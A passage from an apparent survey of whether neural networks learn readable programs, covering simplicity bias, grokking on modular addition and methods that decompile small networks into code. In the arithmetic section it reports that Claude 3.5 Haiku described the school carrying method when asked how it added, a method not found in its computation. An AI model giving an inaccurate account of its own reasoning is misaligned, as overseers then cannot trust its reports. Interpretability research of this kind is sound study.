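Transformers should therefore generalise on the limited parity, but in experiments they fail even for moderate values such as k = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues attribute this to the program's length. For k = 64, the list has 65 entries, while the test for more than 64 a's, `#[a] > 64`, needs only one comparison with a 7-bit number. They prove that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the length of the C-RASP₊ program, improving on earlier doubly exponential bounds. The new bound is exponential in k for the limited parity but polynomial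 in k for the simple comparison.

In their experiments, a four-layer transformer was at least 93.8 per cent accurate on the simple comparison for every k from 2 to 64, on strings up to three times as long as those in training. It failed on limited parity at moderate k. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so it is consistent with the failure but doesn't prove that it must happen.

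The hypothesis is still under revision. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026) treats C-RASP as too broad for useful bounds and asks whether a smaller class would do better. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers, each trained on a single artificial task. Within these limits, the evidence contradicts the strong claim that networks only interpolate between training examples. Some trained transformers are right on inputs ten times longer than any in training, and Huang and colleagues could often recover a short RASP program from small transformers that generalise in this way.

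Here too, the programming language determines what counts as short. In Python, limited parity can be written as `n%2==0 and n<=2*k`, which hardly grows with k. In C-RASP, the program's length is proportional to k, and this length better predicts what a transformer learns.

### Do networks prefer simple functions?

Sutskever noted that networks with far more weights than they need still generalise. One explanation is that most settings of the weights compute simple functions, so a network is biased towards simple functions before training starts.

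To test whether networks favour simple functions before training, researchers fill a network with random weights and write down the function it computes. With seven input bits, the function is a table of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible tables. If all were equally likely, the same table would almost never appear twice, and nearly every table would look like coin flips. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports that simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones, both for a single unit and for a network with 64 hidden units. For the single unit without a constant term, the paper also proves a bias towards tables of mostly zeros or mostly ones.

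The experiments measure simplicity by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a table consists of repeated patterns, as in a file that compresses well. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews the results and finds that the bias is exponential and holds for many ways of choosing the random weights. The probability of a function f is roughly limited by

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(f) − b)

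where K̃(f) is the measured complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. This resembles Solomonoff's weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a program of length ℓ. Even among tables with equal numbers of zeros and ones, networks favoured regular ones such as 0101…, where the answer is simply the last input bit.

The resemblance is only partial, because the formula sets an upper limit, which means complex functions must be rare but simple ones may be rare too. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that random deep networks compute functions whose answers usually stay the same under large changes to the input. Such functions are simple by several measures, but the paper notes that not every simple function is likely to appear. Parity is an extreme example. Its program is three lines long and its table follows the regular pattern 01101001…, but changing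 any single input bit changes the answer.

These experiments also concern random weights, and training might select functions differently. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) uses the bias to explain why trained networks generalise. That explanation works only if gradient descent finds the functions that fit the data in roughly the same proportions as random weights produce them. The results on parity are at least consistent with this, since random weights almost never produce parity and gradient descent rarely finds it on uniform inputs.

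*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* points out that we shouldn't expect a network to predict the output of a good pseudorandom generator. This is a short program that turns a short seed into a long string that no efficient method can tell from coin flips. Solomonoff induction would soon predict the string, but every efficient learner would fail, so the failure isn't specific to gradient descent. Failing to learn hidden parities does count against gradient descent, because another method can find the parity from 60 examples with a few thousand additions.

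## Do trained networks contain programs that can be read out?

A network that gives correct answers on inputs far longer than any in its training must have learned some kind of rule, but finding out how it applies that rule requires looking at its weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that does this, have found parts of some networks that work like small algorithms. For a few kinds of small network, software can now convert the weights into program text.

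### Deep learning as program search

In January 2026, Zach Furman set out the hypothesis that deep learning succeeds because it is a tractable form of program search. On this view, gradient descent finds simple algorithms that explain the data, much as Solomonoff's predictor favours short programs, but by a completely different method. Furman doesn't claim the idea as his own, and in his experience it is common among interpretability researchers and at the leading AI companies, though not in machine learning at large.

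He uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which operates on only a few inputs. The limit on inputs excludes lookup tables, because a piece that received the whole input could store the answer. The values passed between pieces may be continuous.

This notion of a program is much weaker than the one in the objection to neural networks. The Boolean circuit for the parity of 20 bits is a program in Furman's sense, although it can't handle 21 bits. His hypothesis could therefore be right even if networks are still searching circuits. It does contradict Chollet's claim that networks only interpolate between stored examples.

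Some of the evidence is indirect. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on correctly labelled pictures, then trained the same design on the same pictures with random labels. It fitted both sets almost perfectly, but did well on new pictures only when trained on the correct labels. A search for simple programs would give the same result, because the correct labels follow rules and the random ones can only be memorised. Networks with different designs also tend to develop similar internal representations, as if converging on the same solutions. But a preference for simple functions, like the one that random weights show, could explain the first finding without assuming anything about the mechanisms inside the network, so networks whose mechanisms researchers have examined directly are better evidence.

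### Addition on a circle

Furman's main example is a small transformer that adds modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 80 + 50 gives 17 (130 − 113). The network trains on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

It first memorises the training pairs and does no better than chance on the others. If training continues, accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rises to nearly 100 per cent, long after the training error has almost vanished. Alethea Power and colleagues described this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network does:

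1. It places each number n on a circle, at the angle 2πkn/113, by storing the angle's sine and cosine. The frequency k is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle.
2. It adds the two angles by means of trigonometric identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), adds up the scores for several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

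With k = 1, the number 80 lies at 254.9° and 50 at 159.3°. The angles add up to 414.2°, which is the same direction as 54.2°, where 17 lies. No step has to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

A single frequency barely separates neighbouring answers. For 80 + 50 with k = 1, the correct answer 17 scores 1 and the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998. The table shows the scores for the same sum with five higher frequencies.

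| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

At these frequencies, no wrong answer scores higher than 33 does, so the correct one wins clearly.

The circular pattern is absent from the weights while the network is only memorising, and it forms at about the time accuracy on new pairs rises. This is strong evidence that gradient descent can replace a table with a rule. The rule is compact, but it isn't uniform, since it covers only the numbers from 0 to 112, and a programmer would write `(a+b)%113` instead. Training moved on from the table because it included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the circular solution needs smaller weights than the table does. Furman concedes that it is unclear how far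 this explanation extends to other networks.

His second example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues traced its connections in 2020 and found that a unit for cars takes input from units for wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn build on units for simpler shapes. The network uses the same edge detectors to recognize many objects. They call such a group of connected units a circuit, which in interpretability means a part of a network.

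### Two unsolved problems

One of the two gaps Furman names in the hypothesis is that nobody has defined what a program is in a space of weights. A table of all 12,769 sums and the rule on the circle compute the same function but are different programs, so the definition has to refer to the weights as well as the outputs. This is difficult because weights change continuously. If one setting of the weights includes a subroutine and another doesn't, one can move from the first to the second in arbitrarily small steps while the network's behaviour changes smoothly, so there is no natural point at which the subroutine disappears.

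The other gap is how local search could find short programs. The training error doesn't measure program length, so something else must make training favour simplicity. Known methods of searching programs by length, such as Levin search, also take exponential time, whereas training a network takes a feasible amount of computation.

Furman looks for the explanation in the map from weights to functions. The training error is L(w) = ℓ(f_w), where f_w is the function the network computes with weights w, and ℓ measures how far that function's outputs are from the right ones. If training could change the outputs directly, it would be easy, because for the usual error measures a straight move towards the right outputs always lowers ℓ. So the difficulty, and any preference for simple programs, should come from how weights determine functions. His suggestion, which he calls speculative, is that simple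 programs may lie on the paths to more complex ones, so that training builds a program in stages instead of picking it blindly from an enormous list.

Gradient descent fails to learn hidden parities, which fits this suggestion, since a half-finished parity program scores no better than chance. But if the suggestion is right, training finds only programs whose parts are useful before the whole is complete, which seriously restricts its search.

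Furman hopes that singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, will help with both problems. The theory studies directions in which the weights can change without affecting what the network computes. Suppose a unit adds v · max(0, u · x) to the output. When v = 0, changing u doesn't affect the output, so the network behaves like a smaller one without that unit. A continuous space of weights therefore contains networks of different effective sizes, and parts can appear or disappear as the weights change.

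The theory's central result concerns a Bayesian learner that weighs all settings of the weights after seeing n examples. The cost of a region of weights is roughly

n · L + λ · ln n

where L is the average loss of the best weights in the region. The number λ is half the number of weights if every direction matters, and smaller if many directions have no effect. As in minimum description length, one term counts errors and the other penalises complexity. With a million examples, a region with λ = 20 has a complexity cost of 276 and a region with λ = 50 has a cost of 691. The learner therefore prefers the first unless the second lowers the total loss by more than about 415.

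This would give networks a preference for simplicity that isn't written into the training error. But the classical theory covers Bayesian learners, not gradient descent, and a small λ isn't the same as a short program. Daniel Murfet and others have begun to connect the two, so far only for a toy learning machine.

### Messy networks and a microprocessor

Furman admits that networks as clean as the one for modular addition are very rare. In most networks researchers examine, single units respond to several unrelated things, and the explanations cover only a small part of what the network does. If trained networks contained programs, one might expect researchers to have found more of them by now.

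Furman replies by citing a 2017 experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, the microprocessor of several early home computers and game consoles, while it ran three video games. In one test, they disabled its transistors one at a time and recorded which games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. A neuroscientist might have concluded that the ones needed only for *Donkey Kong* were responsible for that game, but they perform elementary operations that happen to matter more in it. The methods didn't reveal how the processor works, even though all it does is run programs. Furman argues that networks could also contain programs that such methods miss, because the programs may not be organised at the level of single units.

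The experiment shows that disorder at one level is compatible with order at another, but it can't show that networks have any such order. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that it ran programs, whereas we don't know this about a trained network. Used alone, the reply would let defenders of the hypothesis dismiss every negative finding. Furman seems aware of this, since he says that interpretability can't yet settle the question.

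### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a program in a language model, because a short program can do it. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several open language models answer short arithmetic questions. They traced most of the computation to a small share of the units in the feedforward layers. Each of these units responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain remainder, and raises the scores of the answers that fit. They called this combination of units a "bag of heuristics".

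Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in 2025 when they traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two results gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which they did not find in its computation.

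Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported contrary evidence the same year. They found that three medium-sized language models arrange numbers along a helix and add by rotating positions on it, much like the network for modular addition.

These findings are less contradictory than they look. Each frequency in the modular addition network is also only a rough cue. For example, at k = 14, the wrong answer 33 scores 0.99. The cues work together because they all come from one formula, which covers every pair of numbers. A collection of separately learned patterns may leave gaps, and one can't tell from the patterns where they are. In all three studies, the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so the results are weak evidence about models that do write them out.

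Even a bag of heuristics fits Furman's definition, since it consists of simple pieces with few inputs. That suggests the definition is too broad. A stricter test is whether someone can write a short program that behaves like the network on every input it handles.

### From recurrent networks to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that automates this test for small recurrent networks and produces a Python program in four steps.

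1. **Train a small network.** MIPS tries networks of increasing size until one answers every test case correctly, then searches for the smallest that still does.
2. **Simplify the weights.** Many settings of the weights behave identically. For example, one can rotate the coordinates of the state if the next matrix rotates them back. MIPS looks for an equivalent setting with many zeros and whole numbers.
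3. **Find discrete states.** The network's state is a list of decimals, but on these tasks the states often gather in tight clusters or on a regular grid. MIPS translates clusters into bits and grid points into whole numbers.
4. **Find formulas.** The network is now a set of lookup tables. MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce them and inserts these into a ready-made loop.

In a one-dimensional example of step 3, the states 0.7, 3.1, 5.5 and 12.7 equal 0.7 plus 2.4 times 0, 1, 2 and 5, so the network has in effect stored those four whole numbers.

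For the addition of two binary numbers, the states form four clusters, which stand for two bits. With the variables renamed, the body of the extracted loop is

```
digit = carry ^ c ^ d
carry = carry + c + d > 1
```

where c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, starting from the right. If both are 1 and nothing has been carried, the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The network had learned the rule for carrying, which is what Chollet says a transformer fails to do when it adds. Because the result was ordinary code, Michaud and colleagues could use a verification tool to prove that it adds any binary numbers correctly. No number of test cases could have established this for the network.

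Exact code can still be hard to understand. When a network has learned to sum the last five numbers, the method without step 2 produces a program with five variables that start at values such as 198 and 483 and mix with one another in every pass. With step 2, the method produces a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, meaning that it produced a program that was right on every test case. Successes include the parity of all the bits so far, the sum of the last seven numbers and the motion of a body on a spring. It failed on addition in bases 3 to 7 and on finding the largest number so far. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, was shown examples and had to write the code directly. It solved 30 of the tasks and failed on 13 that MIPS solved. That comparison is too old to apply to current language models.

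The 30 failures are more informative, because Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks on which their recurrent networks reached perfect accuracy. So for almost half the tasks, the network was always right on the tests, but the method couldn't turn it into a correct program. The researchers give two main reasons. In some networks the grid is slightly distorted, so a few entries in the lookup tables are wrong and no formula fits. Others, such as those that find the most frequent number, compute with continuous quantities, and the method can handle only bits and whole numbers.

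The computation in step 3 also grows steeply with the number of clusters, because MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to them. There are 24 ways for four clusters, 40,320 for eight and about 21 trillion for sixteen.

### From transformers to RASP

Huang and colleagues work in the opposite order for transformers. They first translate the whole network into a program in their dialect of RASP, then remove the unnecessary parts.

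A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position, and every layer adds its results to this list. The list is therefore a sum, and the translation relies on tracing each term back through the layers to the tokens or their positions. Huang and colleagues give each such path its own variable and multiply the matrices along it into one table, whose rows and columns stand for tokens or positions. An entry in this table might show how strongly the token 9 attends to the token 10, whereas an entry in the original weights connects two coordinates that have no fixed meaning.

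Layer normalisation mixes the paths, because it rescales the list at each position by its spread, which depends on all the terms together. Huang and colleagues replace the spread with a constant, which makes the operation linear. They prove that if this replacement doesn't change the transformer's output, some program in their dialect computes exactly what the transformer computes, and that one can construct it from the weights. In practice the replacement changes the output at least slightly, and for some networks it destroys the behaviour.

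The first program is usually very long, although for a network with one layer and one attention head it has only 13 lines. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000. Each of that layer's four heads may compare any variable with any other, which together takes about 16 million lines. The program for all four layers has 16,201,616 lines.

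The method prunes by putting an adjustable gate on every connection. Closing a gate replaces the signal with a constant. Training then adjusts the gates to leave as few connections as possible while keeping the output close to the original network's. Pruning starts with whole components, then moves to single paths and finally to pairs of variables inside an attention head, so the full program never has to be written out. When the task is to find the most frequent letter in a string, the program of 16,201,616 lines and a 56-line program from a smaller network both shrink to the same three lines.

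The last stage replaces the remaining tables and functions, where possible, with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the same token", "attend to the position before" or "keep only the largest entry". This worked for 34 per cent of the operations that select positions, 30 per cent of those that produce the output scores and 19 per cent of those that process single positions. The rest remain tables of numbers, which a person has to interpret using plots.

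A decompilation counts as successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90 per cent of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. The two agree on an input if they make the same prediction at every position that counts in training. The program is compared with the network, not with the correct answers, so a faithful program should reproduce the network's mistakes. The 90 per cent threshold makes this standard looser than the one for MIPS.

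### An extracted program, line by line

One of the shortest results comes from a network for nested brackets. Its strings use a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, with at most four brackets open at a time. After each symbol, the network has to state what may come next: an a, a b or the end of the string. With the variables renamed, the program is:

```
shares = aggregate(everyone, token)
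rule   = f(shares)
scores = project(rule, same)
answer = sigmoid(scores)
```

The first line averages over all positions so far to get each symbol's share, including that of a marker that opens every string. After the marker and a, a, b, a, the shares are 1/5 for the marker, 3/5 for a and 1/5 for b.

The second line applies a function f to these shares at each position. In effect, f allows an a if the share of a exceeds that of b by less than four times the marker's share. It allows a b if a has the larger share, and it allows the string to end if the two shares are equal. Here a is ahead by 2/5, which is more than zero but less than 4/5, so a bracket may open or close, but the string may not end. The marker is needed because averaging removes the absolute counts. Since the marker occurs exactly once, the network can use its share as the value of one symbol.

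The third line uses the results unchanged as scores for the three possible continuations. The fourth line turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, and the network allows every continuation whose number is above one half.

The same four lines work for a string of 10 symbols or 100. But the function f in the extracted code is still a small feedforward network, so the code doesn't state the rule in words or inequalities. Huang and colleagues did the hardest part of interpreting the code themselves, inferring what f does by comparing sample inputs with their outputs.

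The extracted program for sorting has five lines and comes from a network with a single layer and a single attention head. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the network first writes the smallest number. At each later step, it attends most strongly to the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote. When no larger number exists, its attention spreads out and it ends the list. The method suits attention, which compares one item with all the others at once, though few programmers would sort this way.

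A program with few lines can still be complex. The program for counting from one number to another, for example, contains a table with about 150 rows and 150 columns that maps 12 to 13, 13 to 14 and so on. The table amounts to "add one", but the network stores each entry separately, and nothing in the table would produce the successor of a number outside it.

### Which networks yielded a program

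Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they tried many sizes and settings and chose the network that did best on long inputs. The table groups the tasks by whether that network was at least 90 per cent accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols.

| Kind of task | Accurate on long inputs | Of these, decompiled | Not accurate on long inputs | Of these, decompiled |
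|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This supports the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists, and it also provides the programs themselves, which accuracy tests can't. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on the right of the table to the networks rather than to their method, because a network that has learned special cases has no short program to extract.

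That interpretation is plausible but not fully established. One of the three algorithmic failures is binary addition, where the network was right on only half of the inputs even at the training lengths, so it had not learned the task. Five other networks did generalise but still couldn't be decompiled, because they no longer worked as before when layer normalisation was made linear. A failure can therefore mean that the network has no short program, or that its program depends on an operation the method can't translate.

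Six networks were at least 99.4 per cent accurate at the training lengths but failed on long inputs. Decompilation could have failed only because the program also had to reproduce their erratic answers on long inputs, so Huang and colleagues compared program and network again using only inputs of up to 50 symbols. Three of the six could then be decompiled, but three still couldn't. At least by this method, some networks that are almost always right on familiar lengths contain no short program. Those three are the clearest evidence here against a general claim that training finds simple programs.

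Whether a network can be decompiled also depends heavily on chance. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight tasks, varying only the random starting weights. For finding the most frequent letter, all ten generalised and yielded the same program. For counting, only one generalised, and only that one could be decompiled. On a task with three interleaved strings, however, two networks could be decompiled even though none of the ten generalised.

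### A circuit for one template, a program for all lengths

Interpretability researchers already had methods for finding the parts of a transformer that matter for a given behaviour. These methods produce a circuit, which is a graph of the important components and the connections between them. Huang and colleagues distinguish a circuit from a program. A circuit is usually specific to one template, such as sentences of a fixed form with the names in fixed places, and it does not show what each component computes.

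Copying a string with no repeated symbols shows the difference between a circuit drawn over positions and the extracted program. To continue the copy after the symbol 23, a network has to find the earlier 23 and output the symbol that followed it. That symbol could be at any position, so the circuit needs a connection from every position to the output and grows with the length of the string. The program uses the same two operations for every length. The first records at each position which symbol came before it. The second finds the position whose record matches the current symbol and copies the symbol there.

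This same difference between circuits and programs underlies the objection to neural networks, but here it applies to descriptions of an existing network. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a description that treats positions one by one misses part of its structure. For example, the ten networks that find the most frequent letter had seven different graphs after pruning, because they did the computation in different components, but all seven graphs gave the same program.

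Researchers do not yet know whether any of this carries over to large language models. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, since its training data include so much grammar and knowledge of the world. They find it more plausible that such models contain small programs for particular tasks. Their best example is the copying program, because researchers have found the same two-step mechanism, known as an induction head, in real language models.

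## Can a network be built so that it trains into code?

Some of the transformers that Huang and colleagues tried to decompile stopped working when layer normalisation was made linear, and MIPS failed on recurrent networks whose states didn't form a clean grid. One can avoid both problems by restricting the network before training so that any weights it ends up with correspond to a program. The translation into code then always succeeds, but gradient descent may have more trouble finding good weights.

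Earlier designs borrowed parts of a computer without producing readable code. In 2014, Alex Graves and colleagues built the Neural Turing Machine, a network with an external memory that it could address by location or by content. A year later, Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU, which applied one small set of weights repeatedly to a grid of numbers. It learned to multiply binary numbers, and some trained copies gave correct answers for numbers far longer than those in training. Both designs reuse their parts, as programs do. But a Neural Turing Machine reads a weighted mixture of many memory cells at once, and each cell holds a list of decimals, so understanding what it does still requires interpreting its weights.

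### A transformer with named variables

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) made translation into code their goal. As in Tracr, each component of a Transformer Program writes its result to its own coordinates instead of adding it to a shared sum, so every result is a separate named variable. The first two variables are `tokens` and `positions`. Each variable takes one of k values, where k is usually the maximum input length.

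An attention head uses three variables. The first determines what the head looks for, the second is the variable it searches, and the third holds the value it copies. The head's rule matches each value of the first variable to a single value of the second. The head attends only to the nearest position that matches, or to the first position if none does. Researchers call this hard attention because the head copies one value instead of mixing several. A second kind of head counts the matches.

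Each feedforward module reads two variables and outputs a new one. If each variable can take k = 8 values, the module has only 64 possible inputs, so the software can try them all and print a lookup table. Only the last step uses decimals. It uses a table of weights to add up what each variable contributes to the score of each possible answer, then picks the answer with the highest score.

In the simplest test, the input alternates between letters and digits, and the network has to recall which digit followed a letter earlier. For a1b2b2a the answer is 1. A network with two layers and one head per layer got every test case right, using the induction mechanism that researchers have found in language models. Its first head copies the previous symbol. With the variables renamed, the generated Python contains rules like these:

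```
if reader == 2: return source == 1
if reader == 3: return source == 2
```

Here `reader` is the position that reads and `source` is the position it reads from. A programmer would write only `source == reader - 1`. The generated code continues case by case and covers only ten positions, so it is not uniform.

### How gradient descent makes a discrete choice

A head that must read one of three variables faces a three-way choice, and there are no small steps from one option to another. Friedman and colleagues therefore give each option a score and let training adjust the scores. Suppose that `tokens` has a score of 2, `positions` has 1 and the output of an earlier head has 0. Each time the network runs during training, the method, called Gumbel-softmax, does the following:

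1. It adds random noise to each score. The noise is −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. It divides the three results by a number τ, the temperature.
3. It turns them into shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each result and dividing by the total.

The head then reads a mixture of the three variables in these proportions. If the noise happens to be 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, the scores become 2.2, 2.5 and −0.3, and the shares depend on the temperature:

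| Temperature | `tokens` | `positions` | Earlier head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

At a high temperature every option contributes, so the slope of the error shows whether using a little more of another variable would reduce it. At a low temperature one option gets nearly the whole share. The noise sometimes gives the largest share to an option that currently scores lower, so training tests those options too. With these scores, `tokens` gets the largest share in 67 per cent of runs, `positions` in 24 per cent and the earlier head in 9 per cent.

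Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, which is called annealing. After training, they drop the noise and keep the highest-scoring option, here `tokens`.

### Accuracy and program length

The main tests were seven small tasks from the original work on RASP, with inputs of up to 8 symbols, or 16 for the bracket tasks. Friedman and colleagues counted how many individual output symbols were right. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, 2026) trained new networks of the same design and also counted how many complete answers were right. The table gives the best network for each task. The line counts are for the 2023 programs after automatic shortening.

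| Task | Symbols right, Friedman and colleagues | Lines of Python | Complete answers right, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 160 | 100% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 635 | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 713 | 99.8% |
| Check brackets of one kind | 99.3% | 892 | 98.6% |
| Check brackets of two kinds | 99.1% | 733 | 95.8% |
| Count the symbols that are equally frequent | 98.4% | 423 | 97.5% |
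| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.7% | 666 | 16.5% |

The learned programs are far longer than necessary. Friedman and colleagues write a three-line program that reverses strings of any length. The learned program for reversal takes 713 lines, including some library functions, for strings of up to 8 symbols.

Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length and the number of different symbols to 16, both designs got worse, but in the hardest case the Transformer Program fell more than 50 percentage points behind.

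On real text, the restrictions did little harm to performance. For finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, the Transformer Program had an F1 score (which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of names found) of 76.1, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. It sorted news texts into four topics with 90.8 per cent accuracy, against 91.7. The sorting task was among the largest, with texts of up to 64 words and a vocabulary of 10,000. But a method that uses only which words occur reached 89.6 per cent, so the task hardly tests whether a program can process a sentence. Friedman and colleagues also compared their programs only with small transformers they had trained on the same texts, and any large language model would be a much stronger competitor.

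### Why training misses the short program

A Transformer Program with two layers and one head per layer can represent the three-line solution for reversal, but training doesn't find it. To investigate why, Friedman and colleagues set parts of the solution by hand and left the rest to gradient descent, using strings of up to 16 symbols.

Three runs that started from random weights got 23 to 24 per cent of the symbols right. When both attention heads and the choice of variables that the feedforward module reads were set by hand, the runs reached 99.9, 99.9 and 80.8 per cent. They still reached about 95 per cent when training also had to find which variables the module reads. But when training instead had to find which variables the second head reads, accuracy fell to between 14 and 20 per cent, although everything else was in place. Gradient descent could fill in the arithmetic but couldn't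 find which variables the second head should read. This resembles the problem with hidden parities, where a nearly finished solution may score no better than a wrong one.

Training often finds a collection of rough rules instead. In one sorting program of about 300 lines, a head looks for a 1 near the start of the output and for a 4 further on. Finding a 1 raises the score of the answer 1 at the first two positions. The program is more than 99 per cent accurate on short inputs, but it works much like the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models. Writing such rules in Python makes them easier to inspect, but they still don't form a single algorithm.

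Accuracy can also drop when mixtures turn into choices. Lee and colleagues trained a network to add numbers of one or two digits. While its choices were still soft, the network got 90.5 per cent of the sums right at one point, but the program extracted then got only 14.2 per cent. Presumably the later parts of the network had learned to work with the mixtures, which the program no longer supplied. Training until the choices had hardened gave 56.1 per cent. The best program, after changes to the training data and a larger network, got 76.3 per cent. The method has therefore not yet produced a correct program for school addition, Zaremba's example of a short program, even for two-digit numbers.

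### What one can do with the code

One of the counting programs had a perfect score on its test set, but Lee and colleagues found an error in it using a constraint solver. Given seven 4s, the program outputs 6. They read the code and saw that it counts to seven correctly but can't output 7, because no training example had 7 as an answer and the table of possible answers stops at 6.

They then ran another network of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols and found 42 errors, all on inputs where some symbol occurs six or seven times. They added training examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, all of which were right on every input. This doesn't establish that the networks are correct on inputs of eight symbols. The solver quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. On the related task of counting equally frequent symbols, it took about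 100 minutes for one input length and hadn't finished the next length after eight hours.

The code for ranking symbols by frequency was less helpful. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. It correctly counted four 4s, but in the final table of weights, this count lowers the score for 3 by 8.6 points and the score for 4 by only 1.4, which is enough to put 4 in second place instead of 3. Lee and colleagues could explain this error, but they didn't work out how the program, which has 96 learned components and over 2,000 lines, ranks symbols in general.

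### Shorter programs from a different relaxation

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changes how the choices harden by gradually moving from softmax to sparsemax during training. Sparsemax sets small shares to exactly zero. For the scores 2.2, 2.5 and −0.3 at a temperature of 1, it gives shares of 0.35, 0.65 and 0, where softmax gave 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03. The heads can also combine exact matching with graded scores, and the numerical variables include information about position.

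The programs became shorter on every task tested. The program for ranking by frequency went from 1,334 lines to 894. The one for sorting questions by type went from 5,520 lines to 827, while its accuracy fell from 84.2 to 83.6 per cent.

The gains in accuracy are less convincing. For counting equally frequent symbols, Lai-Dang and colleagues report an improvement from 66.8 to 91.8 per cent, but Friedman and colleagues had reached 98.4 per cent with the original design. When Lee and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the adaptive changes, average accuracy on the ranking task fell from 81.8 to 65.0 per cent. Differences in training may explain both discrepancies, in which case neither comparison is strong evidence about the design.

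### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, aim for formulas instead of long lists of cases. The variables in their Discrete Transformer are numbers that may have decimals. Each attention head only copies a number from one position to another. Small feedforward modules do the arithmetic, each reading two variables and outputting one. The last step takes a weighted sum of the variables, with fixed weights.

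Annealing hardens the choices here too, with a temperature that falls from 10 to 0.1. The error drops first, and the network settles on its final choice of variables a little later. Zhang and colleagues then translate the trained network in three stages:

1. **Attention.** They record where each head attends on a set of validation sequences and test two hypotheses. The head may always copy from a fixed distance back, or it may copy the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. Heads that fit neither turned out not to affect the result.
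2. **Arithmetic.** For each module, they collect pairs of inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the pairs. Their software breeds formulas by mutation and selection.
3. **Assembly.** They start from the final sum, drop variables with very small weights and replace each remaining variable with its formula until only the inputs are left.

Take the parity of the last two bits. At each position, the network has to output the XOR of the current bit x and the previous bit. Two heads both learned to copy the previous bit, and one module learned a product. With the two copies merged and the variables renamed, the extracted code amounts to

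```
prev = x, one position back
h = 3.57 * (prev - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
y = -0.56 * h + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * prev
```

For two ones, h is 0.63 and y is −0.01, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. For a one and a zero, y is 1.00. Multiplying out the brackets and ignoring small rounding errors gives

y = x + prev − 2 · x · prev

This is exactly XOR if both inputs are bits. The network learned this polynomial form from examples alone. The raw code is hard to recognise, though, and the result is readable mostly because algebra software simplified it.

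On 24 whole-number tasks, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, the programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were always right on 20, and MIPS was always right on 21. Both fell short on dividing a binary number by three, checking brackets and simulating a particle in a magnetic field. The Discrete Transformer's program for the magnetic field task was right 2 per cent of the time. Its program for binary addition, which MIPS had solved, was wrong in about 1 per cent of cases. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search can't express, so the choice of tasks somewhat favours their method.

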